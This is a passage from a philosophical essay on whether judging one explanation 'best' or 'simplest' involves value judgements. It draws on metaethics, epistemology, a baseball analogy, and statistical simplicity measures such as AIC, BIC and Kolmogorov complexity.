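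Even if "best" cannot be defined in neutral terms, neutral descriptions might still entail ratings. Foster points out that "bachelor" entails "male", although "male" does not mean "bachelor". By Hare's own test, one statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first and rejects the second must have misunderstood something. Foster thinks this is true of a person who grants that a strawberry is sweet, juicy, firm, red, large and ripe but denies that it is good. I doubt it, since the person may like tart strawberries. The case is stronger for an explanation that beats its rival on every listed feature. But even there, only the whole list would entail that the explanation is better, which does not help in the usual case, where one explanation is simpler and another explains more.

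### Identity

The identity proposal builds on Harman's reply to Moore, which uses the example of water and H2O. Its defender says that "best explanation" and "simplest explanation" are related as "water" and "H2O" are, so the openness of Moore's question shows only that we can't tell whether the two are identical by thinking about words.

Moore considered a similar case and drew the opposite conclusion. Physicists can say which vibrations of light reach the eye when we see yellow, but, he wrote, the vibrations "are not themselves what we mean by yellow". That is true, and someone who identifies yellow with a physical property can accept it, because their claim is about what yellow is and Moore's test shows only what we have in mind.

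A claim that being the best explanation is the same thing as being the simplest would need support like that for the claim that water is H2O. People had to use the word "water" for a particular stuff, the liquid in rivers and rain, and chemists had to find that this stuff is H2O and that its composition explains how it behaves. Hilary Putnam illustrated the importance of composition in the 1970s by imagining a planet where a liquid that looks and tastes like water has a different chemical make-up. Most philosophers agree with him that the liquid would not be water, whatever the planet's inhabitants call it.

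For explanations, we would first need an agreed way to pick out the quality that "best" refers to. To borrow Lipton's idea, it might be whatever good explanations share that makes them give understanding. We would then have to find that this quality is simplicity, not just that good explanations strongly tend to be simple. If the two are the same property, the better explanation must always be the simpler one, so a single case in which the less simple explanation is better refutes the identity. The football on the back seat looks like such a case. A defender could reply by identifying the quality with some weighted combination of simplicity and scope, but would then have to say what fixes the weights.

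Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons (1992) raised a more general difficulty, as Sayre-McCord reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They argued that the thought experiments that support the identity of water with H2O give a different result for moral words. Their point also applies to explanations. Suppose scientists on another planet, like us, use "best explanation" when they decide what to believe, but they apply it to the explanation that accounts for the most facts, while we apply it to the simplest. If "best" worked like "water", they would be talking about a different property, and we would not disagree when they called one explanation best and we called another best. But it seems that we would disagree.

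The defender can say that the driver and her brother disagree about whether there was a thief, which they can do even if they mean different things by "best". But people can agree about what happened and still disagree about which explanation was better. Two historians may both be sure that phlogiston never existed, yet argue over whether phlogiston theory was the better explanation of combustion on the evidence available in 1770. If one means "simpler" and the other "more general", the argument should stop once they notice this, but it probably would not.

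Another objection concerns the phrase "in virtue of". People say that theft is the better explanation in virtue of being simpler. If being better and being simpler are one property, then theft is also simpler in virtue of being better, which sounds backwards. Väyrynen (2009), in *Normative Appeals to the Natural*, discusses this objection to the view that goodness is pleasure. Identity holds in both directions, but "in virtue of" holds in only one. He doesn't think the objection succeeds, though he doesn't argue the point there. He mentions one possible reply, that a thing has the single property in virtue of something further. This seems natural for explanations. Theft is simpler because it needs one event instead of two, and the defender can say that needing one event also makes it better.

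The open question therefore does not rule out an identity, but nobody has found convincing evidence for one that involves simplicity alone. Such an identity would also support scepticism about value less than it seems to. The discovery that water is H2O did not show that there is no water, and if the quality of an explanation turned out to be its simplicity, some explanations would still be better than others. Sayre-McCord warned against thinking that a list eliminates explanatory quality, and as a naturalist he could accept an identity without withdrawing the warning. "Best" and "simplest" would then refer to the same property, but we would still think and do different things when we used them. Someone may know which explanation is simplest without knowing that it is best, and calling it best is still a way of recommending it.

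### Elimination

*A new argument for moral realism?* takes the third way, which is to drop the word "best" and use "simplest" instead. The blogger concedes that if we say the best explanation is the simplest one, Sayre-McCord is right that value is still involved. Moore's and Hare's objections don't apply to the replacement, since someone who gives up a word need not preserve its meaning or uses.

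Scientists, too, often replace imprecise ordinary words with more exact terms, as physicists replaced "warm" with a numerical scale of temperature. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. He asked that the new term be exact, fruitful and simple, and similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, though not necessarily all. For example, people once counted whales as fish, but biologists' more exact use of "fish" excludes them.

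Hare's complaint about arbitrary definitions seems to apply here. He wrote that a logician may define technical terms at will, but "good" is the thing the moral philosopher is studying, and someone who changes its function is studying "a figment of his own doing". Foster answers that explications are not arbitrary, because they have to meet requirements like Carnap's. Ordinary words can be explicated too, as logicians did when they gave "or" and "and" exact rules. Hare's complaint is fair against a philosopher who wants to know what people mean by "best explanation", but not against one who wants a better tool for deciding what to believe.

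"Simplest", taken alone, does badly by Carnap's requirement of similarity, because a very simple hypothesis can leave most of the facts unexplained. An adequate substitute would have to say how much a hypothesis must explain before its simplicity counts. Carnap's requirements are also awkward to apply to "best", because they include simplicity and fruitfulness, which are on the usual lists of explanatory virtues. Anyone who uses the requirements to choose between two substitutes is therefore already relying on some of the features in dispute. This circularity need not be vicious, since we can use a standard while trying to state it exactly, but it does mean that someone has to judge which substitute is better.

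The main difficulty for elimination comes after the substitution, and it applies to any neutral substitute, however well chosen:

1. The original rule is "Believe the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence."
2. Striking out "best" gives "Believe the hypothesis that would most simply explain the evidence." If simplicity is a matter of counting events, anyone can work out which hypothesis this rule selects without rating anything.
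3. The driver counts and finds that theft is the simplest explanation. This is a factual finding. Hare held that no instruction follows from factual statements alone, so she can't get from her finding to "Believe it was theft" without the rule.
4. Her brother follows a different rule, "Believe the explanation that involves the most people." His rule is just as exact and just as free of the word "best".
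5. To explain why anyone should follow her rule and not his, she has to say that people ought to believe simple explanations, or have reason to, or that hers is the better rule.

In step 5 she again makes the kind of claim that the substitution was supposed to remove. In the original rule, "best" both selected a hypothesis and recommended it. "Simplest" only selects one, so the recommendation has to come from the rule itself. The blogger grants that someone who justifies the rule will still have to say that we ought to believe the simplest explanation, but adds that this may be only the "ought" of rationality, as when we say that you ought to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. That "ought" would be less like a moral one, but it would still be normative.

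Someone who replaces "best" by "simplest" does not have to say that simplicity makes an explanation *better*, so Sayre-McCord's argument that simplicity cannot be neutral lacks its starting premise. The remaining claim is about believers and their reasons, not the quality of explanations. A philosopher who finds explanatory quality mysterious but has no trouble with reasons for belief could reasonably regard that as progress, though a sceptic who wants to do without both gains much less.

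### The parallel with "justified"

Epistemologists have had a similar argument about the word "justified", and some of them asked for something more modest than any of the three replacements. Alvin Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, grants that "justified" is evaluative and that any correct synonym would be too. He instead asks under what conditions a belief is justified, and requires an answer without epistemic terms such as "has good grounds" or "knows that". His model is act-utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if and only if it produces at least as much net happiness as any alternative. The conditions mention only happiness, but the theory is still about which actions are right. In the same way, a carefully stated linking principle could give neutral conditions for being the better explanation, and its author could still accept that "better" is evaluative.

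Goldman shows how hard it is to meet the requirement. He considers the idea that a belief is justified if it is indubitable for the person who holds it. If "indubitable" means that the person has no grounds for doubt, the condition is epistemic, because "grounds" is an epistemic term. If it means that the person is psychologically unable to doubt the belief, the condition contains no epistemic terms, but it is wrong. During Watergate, he says, someone dazzled by the presidency might have been unable to doubt Nixon's honesty whatever the evidence, but that would not have justified their belief in it.

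The same choice arises in defining simplicity. If a simple explanation is one that makes no needless assumptions, nearly everyone will agree that simplicity is a virtue, but "needless" already contains a judgement about which assumptions an explanation ought to make. Defining the simplest explanation as the one that mentions the fewest events avoids that judgement, but the explanation with fewer events is sometimes worse.

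Jaegwon Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology?"*, thought that a ban on epistemic terms did not go far enough. Someone could obey it and still say that a belief is justified when the believer has a "right to be sure", which is normative in another way. Kim therefore asked for criteria in descriptive terms alone. For explanations, his condition would exclude "makes no extravagant assumptions", since "extravagant" is a criticism, though not an epistemic term. His objection to such a definition was that it leaves its normative terms unexplained, not that it is circular.

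Kim did not expect neutral criteria to make justification itself neutral. He held that to call a belief justified is to say that it is permissible and reasonable to hold it. He also argued that his kind of normative epistemology is possible because epistemic appraisals depend on descriptive facts, so two beliefs can't differ in justification without differing in some other way. Both philosophers thus kept the evaluative word and asked for neutral conditions for applying it. An eliminator gives up the word, and Kim's paper is largely a criticism of a philosopher who seemed to recommend that.

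### Describing the method

W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that philosophers had failed to derive science from sensory experience by logic and definition, and should study how people actually get from experience to science. "Why not settle for psychology?" he asked. Someone who wants to eliminate "best" can similarly replace the instruction "believe the simplest explanation" with the description "physicists believe the simplest explanation". Historians can check whether the description is true, and it contains no "ought" to defend.

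Kim's objection to Quine also applies to this reply. Psychologists can describe how sense experience causes people to form beliefs, but it causes superstitions as well as theories. If epistemologists stop asking which beliefs are justified, Kim argued, they lose the concept of knowledge, because justification is part of it. He also thought that we can't say what someone believes without assuming some norms of rationality. Few naturalists now go as far as Quine seemed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* distinguishes replacement naturalism, which turns epistemology into an empirical science, from cooperative naturalism, which keeps the traditional questions and uses science to help answer them.

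A description can also make the rule explicit. Instead of "the evidence justifies believing it was theft", the driver could say "according to the simplicity rule, which I accept, the evidence justifies believing it was theft". Paul Boghossian describes a general version of this proposal in order to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaepistemology* (2022) gives the example he had in mind, Richard Rorty's suggestion that Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine, who disagreed about whether the Earth moves, were each right by his own standards. Once each claim includes its standards, both can be true, and Bellarmine can accept that Galileo was right by Galileo's standards. But Galileo wanted Bellarmine to change his mind, and for that he needed a reason to prefer one set of standards over the other.

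An anthropologist of science may need only a description of physicists' methods. Harman's sceptic needs more, because the sceptic says that we have no reason to believe in moral facts, and the description implies only that people who use those methods don't arrive at moral facts. The sceptic could add that the methods serve some aim, such as having true beliefs, but would then be defending the rule again. Cuneo would find even this defence too weak, because it gives a reason only to people who have that aim.

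### Refusing to justify the rule

The other reply is to keep the rule as an instruction and not defend it. *A new argument for moral realism?* suggests this, arguing that justification has to stop somewhere and that a bad justification is worse than none. This is reasonable up to a point, since anyone who defends a rule of inference must use some rule in the defence, and people made successful inferences long before philosophers asked for a justification.

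Hartry Field's view of logic develops the reply further. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that whether logic is justified independently of experience is "a matter of policy rather than fact", and that we can ask only whether the policy is good. If we treat the simplicity rule as a policy, we need no facts about justification to support it. But we still use an evaluative term, "good", to describe the policy. Field can say that calling a policy good expresses an attitude rather than reporting a fact, and an expressivist about explanations could have said the same about "best" from the start, without replacing it.

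Declining to defend a rule also doesn't make it neutral. If the driver tells her brother that he ought to believe it was theft, she has made a normative claim, whether or not she can defend it. And a sceptic about morality who doesn't justify the simplicity rule has to allow other people to leave their own principles unjustified. If a moralist declines to justify the principle that it is wrong to burn cats, the sceptic can't object on that ground alone.

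## The comparison with a better baseball team

*A new argument for moral realism?* answers Sayre-McCord by pointing out that nobody concludes that values exist from the fact that some baseball teams are better than others. When we call one team better than another, the blogger writes, we are talking about how many games it wins, not praising it or telling anyone to approve of it. If "better explanation" works the same way, a sceptic about value can still rank explanations.

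Baseball teams raise the same difficulty for Sayre-McCord's argument as kitchen knives do. Good pitching makes a team better, and a radar gun can measure the speed of a fastball. So if his argument works for explanations, it can't be because of the word "better".

### "Good" before a noun

In the 1950s several British philosophers were asking how much more we do than describe something when we call it good. Peter Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, argued that the answer lies in the logic of the adjective. A red book is a book and is red, but a big flea is not a flea and also big, because then it would be a big animal. Geach called adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "big" attributive, and he held that "good" is always attributive. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a color-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together you know that it is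 a red car. You could not learn that it is a good car by combining the information that it is good with the information that it is a car.

"Good explanation" works the same way. Theft is a good explanation of the smashed car window and bad for the driver, and there is no further question of whether theft is simply good.

The features that make a knife good differ from those that make a stomach good. Geach's opponents at Oxford, among them Hare, inferred that the constant element in our uses of "good" must be the act of commending. Geach objected that calling a man a good burglar does not commend him. He compared "good" with "the square of". There is no single number by which you can multiply every number to get its square, yet "the square of" is not ambiguous, and each number has a fixed square. Similarly, he thought, "good" has a definite descriptive meaning once you have the noun, and that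 meaning doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. Somebody who "did not care two pins about cricket" but understood the game could say what makes a good batting wicket, the strip of ground on which the batsman faces the bowling.

Geach's opponents answered that the "good" in "good wicket" is in invisible quotation marks, so that a good wicket is one that cricket fans would call good. Geach replied that we also speak of a good eye or a good stomach, without meaning one that a group of fans would call good.

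A speaker also can't make something a good example of its kind just by preferring it. For example, a fan's loyalty to the worst team in the league doesn't make it a good team. Philippa Foot (1969) asked in *Goodness and choice* whether someone could call certain things good merely because he was ready to choose them. Her general view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), was that public criteria govern the word "good", and that individuals can't replace them with their own attitudes.

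Suppose my team beats yours in the football final. I say, "That's good," and you say, "That's bad." In *Goodness and Advice*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1999) asks which of us is right, and how anyone could find out. Lenman (2018), in *Thomson on goodness*, summarizes her view as being that nothing is good without qualification, only good in some way, such as good at football. We cannot settle whether the result was good, but we may easily agree about which team was better.

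But Thomson would not have described that agreement as value-free. According to the publisher's description of her later book *Normativity*, on Schweitzer Online, she counts "a toaster should toast evenly" and "Frances must move her rook" as normative judgements alongside moral ones, and finds no gap between normative and factual thought. She and the blogger can therefore agree that "A is the better team" states a fact and disagree about whether it is evaluative. It is evaluative in the ordinary sense, because it rates one team above another. The blogger's argument requires that a neutral sentence could replace it without losing anything.

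### Winning more games and being better

"Wins more games" is not quite that sentence. Imagine two teams that have each played a season of 162 games. Suppose that a reasonable estimate of the share of its games a team can expect to win is:

expected share = (runs scored)² / ((runs scored)² + (runs allowed)²)

For Team A this gives 562,500 / (562,500 + 422,500), or about 0.571, which over 162 games is about 92.5 wins. The same calculation gives Team B about 82 wins.

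| | Runs scored | Runs allowed | Actual wins | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 750 | 650 | 85 | 92.5 |
| Team B | 700 | 690 | 88 | 82.2 |

Team B finished three wins ahead, but Team A was probably the better team. A 12–1 victory and a 3–2 victory each count as one win, and Team B may have won an unusual number of close games. Someone can say "B won more games, but A was the better team" without misunderstanding English or baseball, so by Moore's test "better team" does not mean "team that won more games".

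When wins and runs don't identify the better team, the natural response is to look for a more accurate neutral definition, such as the team that would win more often against the same opponents over a long run of games in normal conditions. No one would infer instead that a team's quality is a special property that can't be observed. Such a definition describes a disposition, as "fragile" does. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a team can be better without finishing first. Wins and runs are evidence of which team is better, but they don't define it.

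The revised account also makes sense of the remark that a team won the league because it was the better team. If "better" meant "won more games", the remark would be empty. On the dispositional account, it means a little more, that the result was not just luck. The phrase "normal conditions" needs to be spelled out, since fans could argue about whether a team whose best pitcher is injured has become worse or is only unlucky. But this only makes the description vague, and settling the question either way would not introduce a value judgment.

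The formula could be wrong. Without the squares, it would predict about 87 wins for Team A and still about 82 for Team B. To choose between the two versions, an analyst can apply both to hundreds of past seasons and keep the one that comes closer to the actual results. So a dispute about how much a difference in runs should count is factual, because everyone involved already agrees on what a win is.

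### A game without a rulebook

The rules of baseball define a win, but there are no comparable rules for explanation. Suppose the driver's brother proposes a formula in which covering one more fact is worth two extra events. With the football on the back seat, his formula favors the explanation with the ball and the passer-by. The driver proposes that one more fact should count the same as one extra event, which gives a tie. Unlike the baseball analysts, they can't use past results to test whose formula picks out the better explanations more reliably, because they have no agreed list of better explanations. They could use an aim such as truth or understanding in place of winning, but they would first have to agree on one.

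Geach considered a similar difficulty with "good hygrometer". Someone who knows that a hygrometer is an instrument, but not that it measures humidity, does not really know what the phrase means, he said, but only how to find out. He thought "event" was too empty a word to supply any standard, so that it makes no sense to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event. "Explanation" seems to lie between the two. Everyone would agree that an explanation should help to make sense of something, which is enough to reject "dormative power" as an explanation of why opium causes sleep, but not enough to settle how many extra events one extra fact is worth.

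Explanation has no rulebook, but a practice can have a definite standard that nobody has written down. Children's games often do, and cooks know which knives are good for chopping. So the lack of a rulebook does not make "better explanation" evaluative in some deeper way than "better team". It does leave the blogger's comparison incomplete, because in baseball we can write the neutral sentence and test it, but for explanation we only expect that such a sentence exists.

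### Standards one can ignore

A person who is bored by baseball can still agree that Team A is better. The standard for teams is rule-relative, meaning that a game, a practice or a kind of thing fixes it and anyone can apply it without caring about it. An authoritative standard gives people real reason to comply whether or not they have taken up any particular practice. Philosophers use various names for this distinction. Stephen Finlay's *Defining Normativity* (2025), for example, separates "formal" from "robust" senses of the word "normativity".

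A rule's wording doesn't show what kind of standard lies behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot showed this in 1972 with etiquette. The rule "Don't make personal remarks" doesn't include the condition "if you want to be polite", and people who break it are gauche whatever their purposes. Yet Foot thought it obvious that the rule gives no reason to someone who doesn't care about seeming well-mannered. She then said the same about morality, writing that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She didn't say it about every standard, because she still held that self-interest gives everyone reasons, whatever they want.

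Judgments about which explanation is better appear to be authoritative in a way that judgments about baseball teams are not. The fact that Team A is better does not settle whether to watch it, support it or bet on it. But if theft is much the best explanation of the smashed window, and a good enough one, most people would say that this settles what the driver should believe. She would sound very odd if she agreed that theft was by far the best explanation, had no other evidence, and still said she believed the ball had broken the window.

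The contrast may be smaller if Geach is right that someone who wants a thing of a certain kind will normally choose one they think good. "Better team" guides a gambler, and perhaps "better explanation" guides only people who want to know what happened. The driver sounds odd because we assume she wants to know.

### Belief as a game

Maguire and Woods (2020), in *The Game of Belief*, develop this thought into a theory of reasons for belief. They start with a chess game in which you are about to advance your knight, the strongest move available, when a passer-by threatens to punch you on the nose if you do. You can't weigh a better position against a punch by the standards of chess. But you can ask how much it matters that you win this game, and how much the move would help. You should make the move and take the punch in a world championship, but not in a casual game with a friend.

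Maguire and Woods conclude that there are two kinds of reason. Reasons internal to chess determine which move is correct, meaning strategically best within the rules. Practical reasons, such as the prize or the pain, determine what you "just plain ought" to do, and only these are authoritative. To separate the two completely, they imagine that people will die every time you move, and that more will die the stronger your move is. The strong moves are still strong, but you have no practical reason to play them.

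On their account, evidence works like chess reasons. It determines which belief is correct, and practical reasons determine whether you ought to have the correct belief. The driver needs to know whether to call the police, which gives her a practical reason to be right about the window. The evidence makes theft the correct belief. Together, these give her an authoritative reason to believe it was theft. The two kinds of reason usually agree like this, because being wrong has bad consequences.

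Thomas Kelly, who opposes views of this sort, imagines that you are on your way to see a whodunit when a friend, thinking you have already seen it, mentions that the butler did it. Nothing good will come of believing this, but the evidence is decisive. Maguire and Woods reply that it would be correct to believe that the butler did it, and that someone could fairly criticize you, as a believer, if you didn't. They deny only that you just plain ought to believe it. If they are right, calling an explanation the best settles which belief is correct but not whether you should hold it, much as calling a team better doesn't settle whether you should support it.

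A sceptic about value should hesitate before adopting this theory, because Maguire and Woods regard rule-relative reasons as normative. They doubt that we can express either chess reasons or epistemic reasons "without loss in nonnormative terms", partly because people who break such standards are open to criticism. This doubt seems misplaced for baseball, since it is hard to see what the dispositional account of a better team leaves out. Their case is stronger for a standard that people are currently using. They point out that the move a chess computer rates strongest may not be the correct move for a beginner, so something has to make one standard the "operative" one. Social acceptance is part of what does so. One of the two philosophers is also drawn to a further evaluative condition, which would rule out standards belonging to practices such as torture, while the other has argued against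 any such condition. If acceptance is enough, a sociologist could report which explanatory standards are operative without evaluating anything, but if the extra condition is needed, identifying those standards requires a value judgement.

### Objections to the chess model

Maguire and Woods admit that some results of their theory are startling. If someone offers you enough money to believe a claim, whatever the claim is, the theory suggests that you go against reason by not believing it. They also discuss the parent of a murdered child who has evidence that the child suffered. Believing this would be terrible and would help no one, so they think it plausible that the parent has no obligation to believe it. Many people will accept the conclusion about the parent but reject the one about the money, although the theory treats both cases alike.

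Selim Berker found a stranger consequence. Suppose you have a strong practical reason not to believe some claim, a mild one not to suspend judgement about it, and a mild one to hold whatever attitude is correct. When the evidence is against the claim, you may disbelieve it. When the evidence is balanced, suspending judgement is correct, so you have to suspend. When the evidence strongly favors the claim, belief is correct, but your strong practical reason excludes it. Neither remaining attitude is correct, so the mild reason against suspending can decide between them, and you may disbelieve the claim again, even though the evidence for it is stronger than when you had to suspend. Maguire and Woods accept that this can happen, but they answer that the principle it violates is a rule of good believing and doesn't govern what you just plain ought to do.

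Richard Chappell, in *Why Belief is No Game* (2021), argues against comparing belief to a game. If a demon will destroy the world unless you play chess badly, you play badly and are not irrational. If the demon demands that you believe something absurd, you may be right to take a pill that makes you believe it, but the belief is still irrational. Chappell also imagines someone who has no such pill and goes on believing what the evidence supports, while desperately wishing not to. If belief were like chess, this person would be failing to believe as they ought. Chappell finds that absurd, because they have responded to every reason they had.

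The second example is less damaging than the first. Maguire and Woods say that their verdicts depend on unsettled questions about whether people ought to do what they can't do and how far anyone controls their beliefs. They could add that a person who can't give up a belief has no obligation to. The first example draws on a real difference in how we criticize people. "That was a bad move" criticizes the move, while "that's an irrational thing to believe" sounds like criticism of the person. Maguire and Woods can still say that the belief is bad as a belief, just as the move is bad as a move, and that the criticism sounds harsher because people can stop playing chess but can't stop believing things.

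Chappell's other worry is that if evidence counts only relative to a practice, "genocide-relative reasons" have the same standing as evidence does. The evaluative condition on operative standards would answer this worry, but then those standards could not be described neutrally.

### Reasons for people who want the truth

The philosopher Jonas Olson reaches a similar view of evidence by a different route. He defends an error theory of morality, according to which moral judgements presuppose facts that don't exist, and he argues that the same is true of judgements about reasons for belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he can still accept hypothetical reasons. For example, if you want a true belief about something, you have a reason to believe what the evidence supports. A baseball manager has this kind of reason to sign good pitchers. Olson rejects the sort of reason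 Cuneo defends, which applies to people whatever they want.

Olson is more sceptical than Maguire and Woods, who allow that some reasons are authoritative and leave open whether these rest on value or desire. Cuneo would object that, by Olson's own theory, nobody has any reason to believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether that would count against the theory, since a theory might be true even if no one had a reason to believe it. Olson can also reply that his readers presumably want to know whether morality rests on a mistake, and that this desire gives them hypothetical reasons to consider his evidence. Other critics reject his starting point in ethics, or deny that reasons for belief exist only if moral reasons do.

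Nishi Shah's objection applies most directly to the comparison with baseball. Shah argues that the norms of belief are inescapable. You can decline to play baseball, but you can't live without beliefs, and you can hardly have beliefs without trying to work out why things happen. Geach had made a similar point about action. Not everyone need care whether a chess move is good, but everyone has to choose how to act, so calling something a good way of acting "cannot but serve to guide action".

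David Enoch and Joshua Schechter use this idea to explain when we may rely on our most basic methods of reasoning. They argue that every thinker is rationally required to pursue some projects, such as explaining what we observe, and that we are justified in using a method if such a project cannot succeed unless the method works. Inference to the best explanation is one of their main examples. Their account offers a possible answer to someone who treats explaining as a hobby.

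The comparison also shows how much depends on the word "required". If explaining is only psychologically unavoidable, that alone does not make its standards authoritative. A prisoner whose guards make him play baseball every day can't leave the game, but he can still ask why he should care about winning. Enoch himself has raised this kind of objection against philosophers who try to derive reasons for action from what it is to be an agent. If explaining is instead *rationally* required, as he and Schechter say, its standards may well be authoritative, but then the account rests on a normative claim and can't help anyone who hoped to avoid such claims.

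Another doubt is whether identifying the best explanation settles what to believe. Justin Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even knowing what we ought to do, if we treat this as knowledge of a fact, does not settle what to do. If the same holds for belief, the driver could know that theft is the best explanation, and even that she ought to believe the best explanation, and still have to decide what to believe. Rating an explanation best would then leave open how to respond, just as rating a team better does, and this would not be evidence that explanatory standards are only rule-relative.

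The blogger is therefore right that the word "better" does not commit anyone to values. By using it, the driver who calls theft the better explanation makes no more of a value commitment than a fan who calls Team A the better team. But Sayre-McCord could accept this and ask why the driver should believe the explanation she has ranked first. The baseball comparison would help answer that question only if explanation were a practice that people could ignore without going wrong, which Chappell, Shah and Cuneo deny.

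## Simplicity: exact measures and the choice between them

Of the explanatory virtues, simplicity comes closest to having a neutral formula. Statisticians have several exact formulas for it, and anyone who can count and take logarithms will get the same answer from a given formula. But different formulas can rank the same two hypotheses in opposite orders.

In *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (2002), the philosopher of science Elliott Sober separates three tasks: measuring simplicity, justifying its use as a sign that a hypothesis is plausible, and deciding how much weight it should have relative to other merits. A formula that only measures simplicity leaves the other two undone.

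### What to count

A simple hypothesis has little of something, and people count at least five different things:

- Kinds of thing. Chemists explain millions of substances with about a hundred elements.
- Things. A detective who needs one burglar has a simpler story than a detective who needs three.
- Independent assumptions, meaning claims that do not follow from one another and that the hypothesis needs.
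- Adjustable parameters, which are numbers that a hypothesis leaves open until someone sets them to suit the data, like *a* and *b* in y = a + bx.
- Words or symbols in the shortest full statement of the hypothesis.

These counts can conflict. Chemistry uses few kinds of atom but an enormous number of atoms, since a glass of water contains trillions of trillions of them. A theory that treated water, iron and every other substance as a separate continuous stuff would need far fewer things but far more kinds.

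Parameters and assumptions conflict in a way that is easier to miss. Suppose a scientist heats the gas in a sealed pot and plots its pressure (y) against its temperature (x). Sober compares two hypotheses about how such quantities are related:

LIN: y = a + bx

PAR: y = a + bx + cx²

LIN has two adjustable parameters and PAR has three, so LIN is simpler by that count. But setting c = 0 in PAR gives a straight line, so LIN is equivalent to PAR plus the assumption that c = 0. PAR is therefore simpler by the count of assumptions.

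The same thing happens outside mathematics. Psychological egoists hold that all anyone ultimately wants is some benefit to themselves, while pluralists hold that people also ultimately want some things for others. Egoists need only one kind of ultimate desire, and Sober suggests this may be why social scientists often favor their theory. However, egoists must suppose that people who want to help others always believe that helping will benefit themselves. Pluralists don't have to attribute that belief to people, so their theory is simpler if we count beliefs instead of desires.

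We can do this counting without rating anything. But the instruction to prefer the simpler hypothesis doesn't help us choose between LIN and PAR until we specify what to count, and Sober points out that we must also show why simplicity should be measured that way.

### Two formulas

A wiggly curve can pass through every point on a plot, but scientists often prefer a smoother curve that misses most points slightly. Measurements contain errors, and a very flexible curve fits the errors as well as the real relationship. Statisticians call this overfitting. An overfitted curve usually predicts new measurements badly.

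Statisticians therefore compare models by combining fit with a penalty for parameters. A model in this sense is a whole family of curves, such as all straight lines. Let k be the number of adjustable parameters, n the number of data points, and L the maximum likelihood, which is the probability that the best-fitting curve in the family gives to the data. Two widely used formulas are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the 1970s, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

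AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and a lower score is better. Suppose there are 100 data points. Model A has three parameters, and model B has six and fits the data better.

| | k | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | −100 | 206 | 213.8 |
| Model B | 6 | −95 | 202 | 217.6 |

B has the better AIC and A has the better BIC. B's closer fit lowers both of its scores by 10. Its three extra parameters add 2 points each to its AIC, or 6 in all, but about 4.6 each to its BIC, or 13.8 in all. The BIC penalty grows with the number of data points, so if the same values of ln L had come from 28 data points or fewer, B would have had the better score on both.

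Both formulas are as neutral as the baseball formula, with no hidden judgement about A or B, but someone still has to choose between them. One way to choose is to ask what each one estimates.

### What the formulas estimate

Malcolm Forster and Sober's *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994) brought Akaike's work to the attention of philosophers. John Norton's *Simplicity in Model Selection* calls this "quite a revelation", because philosophers had tended to think that judging simplicity took deep human insight and could not be reduced to a mechanical rule.

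Forster and Sober explain that AIC estimates predictive accuracy. If the scientist finds the curve in a family that best fits the first 100 measurements and uses it to predict 100 new ones from the same source, it will usually fit the new data less well, because the scientist chose it to fit the old data. Akaike proved that, under certain conditions, ln L overstates the curve's fit to new data by k on average. Subtracting k corrects for this, and multiplying the result by −2 gives AIC. The penalty for parameters therefore follows from a theorem about prediction and doesn't require assuming that nature is simple.

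Schwarz's BIC instead estimates how probable the data are on average across all the curves in a family. A flexible family contains many curves far from the data, which lower its average. An unweighted average comes to zero even for straight lines, because there are infinitely many of them and nearly all are very far from the data. Sober explains that Schwarz avoided this by giving more weight to the curves near the data.

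A and B can therefore each be better in one respect. AIC indicates that B's best curve would predict new data more accurately than A's, while BIC indicates that the data are about seven times as probable on average across A's curves as across B's. These findings seem to conflict only when someone asks which model is better without saying in what respect.

Choosing an aim doesn't fully determine which formula to use. If the aim is predictive accuracy, AIC has the advantage of being unbiased (its errors average out to zero), but a biased estimator can still be closer to the true value in most cases. Some statisticians also object that AIC is not guaranteed to select the true family as the data accumulate, although Forster thinks this objection relies on the wrong definition of predictive accuracy. Anyone who agrees on the aim can investigate these mathematical disputes without making value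 judgements.

"Model B is better" follows from the AIC scores only with a linking principle, such as "a model is better if it predicts new data more accurately". That principle is very plausible for weather forecasting but less plausible for explanations, since the family of curves that best predicts the pressure in the pot may do nothing to explain why heating a gas raises its pressure.

### Short descriptions

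Length is the most general of the five counts, because it applies to any hypothesis that someone can write down. The computer scientist Jorma Rissanen developed it, from 1978 on, into a method called minimum description length. It selects the hypothesis for which this total is smallest:

length of the hypothesis + length of the data when described with its help

Suppose the data are a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1, except for three misprints. Writing "01 five hundred times" and listing the positions of the misprints is much shorter than writing out all thousand digits. A more complicated hypothesis that predicted the misprints would make the list unnecessary, but it would usually add more length than it saved. Like AIC and BIC, the method balances fit against complexity.

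In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and others defined a measure of this kind that does not depend on anyone's skill at finding short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that makes a given computer print the string and stop. The computer must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program.

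No program can calculate this quantity for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would be a description of the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, people have to use approximations.

The result also depends on the computer. If U and V are two universal computers, their measures of any string x can differ by at most a constant:

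|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant c is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines, and it does not depend on x. The choice of machine hardly matters for a very long string, but it can matter a great deal when comparing two short hypotheses, because c may be larger than the difference in their complexity.

### Green and grue

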